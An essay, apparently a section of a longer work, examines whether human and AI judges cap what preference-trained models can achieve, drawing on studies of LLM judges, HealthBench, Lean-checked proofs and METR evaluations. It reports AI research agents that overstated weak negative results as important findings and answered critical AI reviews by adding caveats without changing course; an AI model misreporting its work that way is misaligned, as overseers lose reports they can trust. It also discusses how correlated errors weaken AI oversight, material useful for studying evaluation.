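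Other errors are hard for a model both to fix and to detect. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model inserted errors into good answers, such as by shortening a database command so that it deleted every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the correction and once without. The researchers kept the pairs in which only the version with feedback fixed the error, and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge which version was better.

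Gemini picked the corrected version 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error by itself, and 72.2% of the time when it could fix the error only with feedback. This does not show that being unable to fix an error causes a model to overlook it, because some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice. Whatever the cause, the gap matters for training because the judge is less reliable on the errors that the policy cannot correct alone.

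A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not solve the problem. When Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, it picked the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. The researchers found that the judge tended to favour changes in style over changes in content. A user who runs the faulty command will discover the error from the consequences.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers also use AI judges to measure whether training has worked. To correct a judge's bias, they can have experts label a random sample, work out the judge's average error on it, and subtract that error from the judge's score on a much larger set. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much expert labelling this can save:

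saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the saving factor is at most 2. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one, however many AI verdicts the developers collected.

The actual saving can be much smaller. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge rejects 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 50 of the right ones, so its verdicts are right 90% of the time. But ρ is only 0.44 and the saving factor is about 1.25, so the developers need about 800 expert labels instead of 1,000. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time but would save no labels.

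The proof assumes right-or-wrong scores, a random sample, an estimate that is correct on average, and a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time. The limit of 2 does not apply when the judge's verdicts are right more often than the model's answers, as can happen when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. In experiments with right-or-wrong scores, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings above 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

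The theorem is about measuring a model rather than training it, and a model can learn from a judge even if that judge would save few expert labels in evaluation. The theorem also applies to human judges, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model, their verdicts cannot replace more than half of the expert labels either.

### A judge that improves with the policy

Simonds and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 7B judge its own solutions. The model improved by 8%, to 43%, and then levelled off, probably because the judge stayed the same. They suggest improving the judge and the policy together. More capable models generally make better judges, so the judge's discernment limit could rise as the policy improved. If that continued without new human ratings or criteria, human skill would no longer set the limit.

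The main objection to AI judges is that they may make the same mistakes as the model being trained. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading judges were more accurate than a group of open models, but six of the leading judges together were worth only about 1.9 independent votes. Adding five of the less accurate open models raised this to 3.8.

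Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model. Some of these errors may have come from conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down, in which case the stated standard was at fault.

Shared errors are also hard to detect by comparing models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that when models share a consistent set of errors, comparing them reveals no contradiction.

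Once a policy becomes more accurate than its judge, further improvement can lower its score. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 and B only 85, because B disagrees with the judge more often. Dorner and colleagues prove that the more accurate model always scores lower on two-choice questions when every model is right wherever the judge is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in practice, where judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. This is the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, with an AI model in place of the human expert. A judge may avoid this ceiling if it can follow a good argument for an answer it would not have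 given.

Improving the judge can therefore remove the human limit only if it uses evidence from outside the two models, such as whether a program ran or a treatment worked. People can supply some of this evidence by checking a random sample of answers. If a shared mistake affects 2% of answers, a sample of 150 will include at least one example about 95% of the time, though the experts checking the sample still have to recognise the mistake.

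## What preference-trained models have achieved

Some preference-trained models have outperformed people in direct comparisons, which seems to refute the idea that human ratings limit how well a model can perform. How much each result proves depends on who judged the work, which people the model was compared with, and whether preference training caused the gain. The cause is usually hardest to establish, because leading models also learn from huge amounts of text and from automatic checks.

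### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

In an early success at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used preference training to teach language models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). People preferred the model's summary to the short one that the post's author had added 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022).

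The researchers also tested a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries. People preferred its summaries to the authors' 43% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two models' figures imply that people would prefer the smaller, preference-trained model's summaries to the larger model's about 67% of the time. Size cannot explain this result, so the experiment is good evidence that training on ratings improved the summaries more than imitation did.

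This result is weaker evidence that the model surpassed good human writers. The human summaries came from Reddit users, who write them for other readers without pay or an editor. The trained models also wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points. On news articles, which the models had not been trained to summarize, their summaries were nearly as good as the human references.

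The raters had not written the references either, so the study did not compare the model with its own raters. The judges were also doing the same kind of rating that had trained the model, so they would probably have missed any faults missed in the training ratings.

A later paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported less favorable results for preference training when it measured how often people preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

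| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19% |
| InstructGPT | 35% |
| Fine-tuned on first drafts | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on drafts revised after written feedback | 51% |

InstructGPT, which had learned from ratings on many kinds of task, won only 35% of its comparisons with human-written summaries. That figure is not directly comparable with the 61% in the earlier study, because InstructGPT had not trained specifically on summaries and the human summaries may have differed in quality. The best model learned from only 100 samples of written feedback on drafts. Its score has a margin of error of five points either way, so it roughly matched the human writers. So few samples may have been enough because an explanation carries more information than a choice between two drafts.

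### Better answers without better exam scores

InstructGPT's best-known result, from 2022, is a comparison with GPT-3 rather than with people. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often failed to do what the user asked, and any rater could see that. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. In Bradley–Terry terms, the better prompt removed about half of InstructGPT's advantage. At least that half came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. InstructGPT had also learned from example answers before it learned from ratings, so the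 remaining advantage did not come entirely from ratings.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after its final training, which included RLHF. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, the average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. GPT-4 did better than most human candidates on several exams, but human ratings explain little of that performance.

The result doesn't show that ratings can't improve exam performance. Raters had mostly judged how well the model answered users' requests, while multiple-choice exams give marks only for picking the right option, not for explaining it more clearly. To find out whether ratings can teach a model law or biology, OpenAI would have had to get ratings of answers in those subjects from people who could judge them, then test the model on new questions.

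### Doctors compared with medical chatbots

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, provides a comparison with experts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 checks each response against the criteria, and its verdicts agreed with doctors' about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

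OpenAI also had doctors write their own responses. Some worked without help, while others saw responses from OpenAI's models and tried to improve them. The unaided doctors scored lowest. Those who saw model responses improved the ones from the September 2024 models but not the ones from the April 2025 models. The later models, o3 and GPT-4.1, matched or beat the doctors on accuracy, completeness, communication, following instructions and understanding the context.

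Doctors wrote the criteria, so the test relies on medical judgement to identify answers better than the ones doctors wrote, which counts against a production limit. But OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. A doctor who writes three correct sentences will meet fewer criteria than a model that writes a page, even if those three sentences are what the patient needs. Unaided doctors may therefore have scored low partly because they wrote shorter answers.

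It is harder to interpret the doctors' failure to improve the newer responses. They may have found nothing left to fix, which would suggest the models had reached the doctors' discernment limit. Or they may have made improvements that the scoring criteria did not cover. Since HealthBench scores are based mostly on content that should be present, deleting two unnecessary paragraphs may not raise a response's score. A second group of doctors could have helped distinguish these explanations by comparing the edited and unedited responses without knowing which was which. A human panel would also have removed the concern that GPT-4.1 was grading its own answers and those of another OpenAI model.

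HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for o3. OpenAI changed its training in several ways between the two models, including by using much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from preference training.

Newer medical tests address some of these weaknesses. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians ask questions that arise in their work, and doctors wrote a separate rubric for each case. Its scoring adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, so a response gains less from being long. The adjustment does not help if the rubric leaves out something important. PhysicianBench, another test in the same collection, gives AI agents 100 cases involving electronic health records. Software checks whether the agent left the record in the right state,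 so that part of the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the text. Rubrics cover the reasoning and documentation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The clearest cases of AI surpassing all human work come from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a computer can check the result. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, proposed by the mathematician Christopher Sogge in 1991. It says roughly that a wave can become extremely concentrated only briefly, so it is much less concentrated at a typical moment. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The AI proof covers every dimension and settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Its main step was a new auxiliary equation. By October 19, OpenAI had a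 version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

OpenAI's system also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, again with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) grows exponentially with the number of values. Researchers had long believed it, and hundreds of papers had relied on it.

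This is an example of the situation Silver and Sutton describe. If experts had rated the idea of disproving the hypothesis before seeing a proof, many would probably have considered it a waste of time. But Lean accepts a valid proof however unlikely its conclusion seems.

A month later, AI settled another old question about the difficulty of computation. The determinant and the permanent are two ways to turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products, but the minus signs make a shortcut possible for the determinant. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut can compute the permanent with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP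 conjecture?* (2026) explains, this is a version of P ≠ NP in which those are the only two operations. The result does not settle P ≠ NP itself.

Anthropic published a proof of VP≠VNP by an internal version of Claude on November 23, and OpenAI published another less than four hours later. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that in more than forty years, mathematicians had proved only that computing the permanent of a table with m rows takes at least on the order of m² log m steps. The new proofs show that the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of m. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said that they went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

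In these cases the judge was a proof checker, and the human baseline was everything mathematicians had achieved on the problem in 35 or 47 years. People still chose the questions, and they have to make sure that the statement in Lean expresses the theorem they care about, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. But a person can read a definition without being able to find, or even follow, a 70-page proof.

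Reliable checking also makes it acceptable for a model to fail most of the time. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its model had attempted. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech et al. consider normal for advanced mathematics. Finding the good proofs would have taken far longer if experts had had to read all of the roughly 4,000 attempts.

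As with AlphaProof and AlphaZero, no comparison model was trained only on ratings, so these results do not show whether ratings alone could have produced the same achievements. They do show that AI trained with some human involvement can exceed human ability.

### Progress on work that nobody can check automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from a study of AI research that all three worked on.

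That study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), took its research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, it gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

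| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Both reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals in the first ten hours of a six-day project and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

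The human baseline was demanding because the original authors had spent months on high-quality papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample. If conferences accept about a quarter of human submissions, two randomly chosen human papers would both be rejected 56% of the time, so the low scores and detailed criticisms are better evidence than the rejections.

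The study measured performance once, so it can show a gap but not that the gap is growing. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, saw a similar difference that June when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another recent model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks.

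METR also measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models usually fail at it. On its original tasks, most of which software could check, that length had been doubling every four months. Its November 2026 update added more open-ended work. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

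In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated the best recent designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

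That is real progress, but nobody can convert it into doublings to compare it with progress on software tasks. The move from one label to the other could be a large improvement or a small one. The claim that the gap is growing is therefore based mainly on comparing fast, well-measured progress on software tasks with progress here that is either slow or poorly measured.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Replacing human raters with AI judges for that kind of work could lower the standard that training aims for.

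In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. If the length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's real figure grew more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmarks.

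These ratios do not isolate the effect of lacking an automatic check. Much of the work inside an AI company is code that software can test, and a model could fail at the work because of unclear instructions, large systems, or knowledge that employees have never written down.

### Weak rewards or weak measurement

The apparently slower progress on open-ended work could have at least two causes. Human judgements may be poor rewards, so models learn less from them, or models may be improving in ways that people fail to measure. Both could be true, because the same experts often supply the ratings for training and for the final test.

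Peer review can be an unreliable measure of the quality of a model's papers. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. If each committee accepts one paper in four, their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, is only 0.33. A model could improve considerably without getting many more papers accepted. Automatically written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer could submit many and announce only the acceptances.

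In the NeurIPS experiments, half of the variation in review scores was attributed to subjective differences. If the other half reflected true quality, one reviewer would be about as accurate as the noisy judge described earlier, whose errors slowed improvement but didn't stop it. But the half that reviewers agree on may include shared tastes, such as a preference for fashionable topics, and training would reinforce those too.

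Weak measurement is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The human reviewers of the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions and found fundamental faults. Those faults were not hard to recognise. The agents had sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times, and the AI reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction.

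In this case, the judging was good enough, but the agents could not make use of it. Weak rewards during training may still be the underlying reason. Raters who see only a finished answer have little opportunity to reward an agent for giving up a bad idea on the second day. Zhao and colleagues suspected that comparisons discourage a model from revising earlier steps, which resembles what the agents got wrong. But an automatic check that scores only the final result does not directly reward good decisions along the way either. Long projects may require skills that no current training method teaches well.

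Separating these explanations requires experiments in which only the reward changes. Some of the results above come close. Stiennon and colleagues compared ratings with imitation, and OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after its final training, but neither study compared ratings with a reliable automatic reward. The evidence on writing is even less controlled. Llama 2's developers attributed superior writing to preference training but did not test that explanation, and the AI prose that trained literary readers preferred came from models fine-tuned on books. CriticGPT's success against paid code reviewers is better evidence, but people also judged that result.

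Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment compared rewards from a fallible AI judge with exact rewards on the same mathematics problems. The model's peak accuracy was about five percentage points lower with the judge's rewards, or about three points lower when a critic helped the judge. The gap could be much larger on problems the judge understands less well, and the experiment did not test human judges.

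A more direct test would train two copies of the same model, with equal computing budgets, on theorems whose proofs mathematicians find hard to assess. One copy would learn from mathematicians' ratings of its proofs and the other from the results of Lean's proof checks. Lean would then check both copies' proofs of new theorems. If the first copy stopped improving while the second continued, the likely explanation would be that the ratings were too weak a reward. If both improved equally but mathematicians rated the first copy's later proofs no higher than its earlier ones, the problem would be that the ratings didn't measure the improvement.
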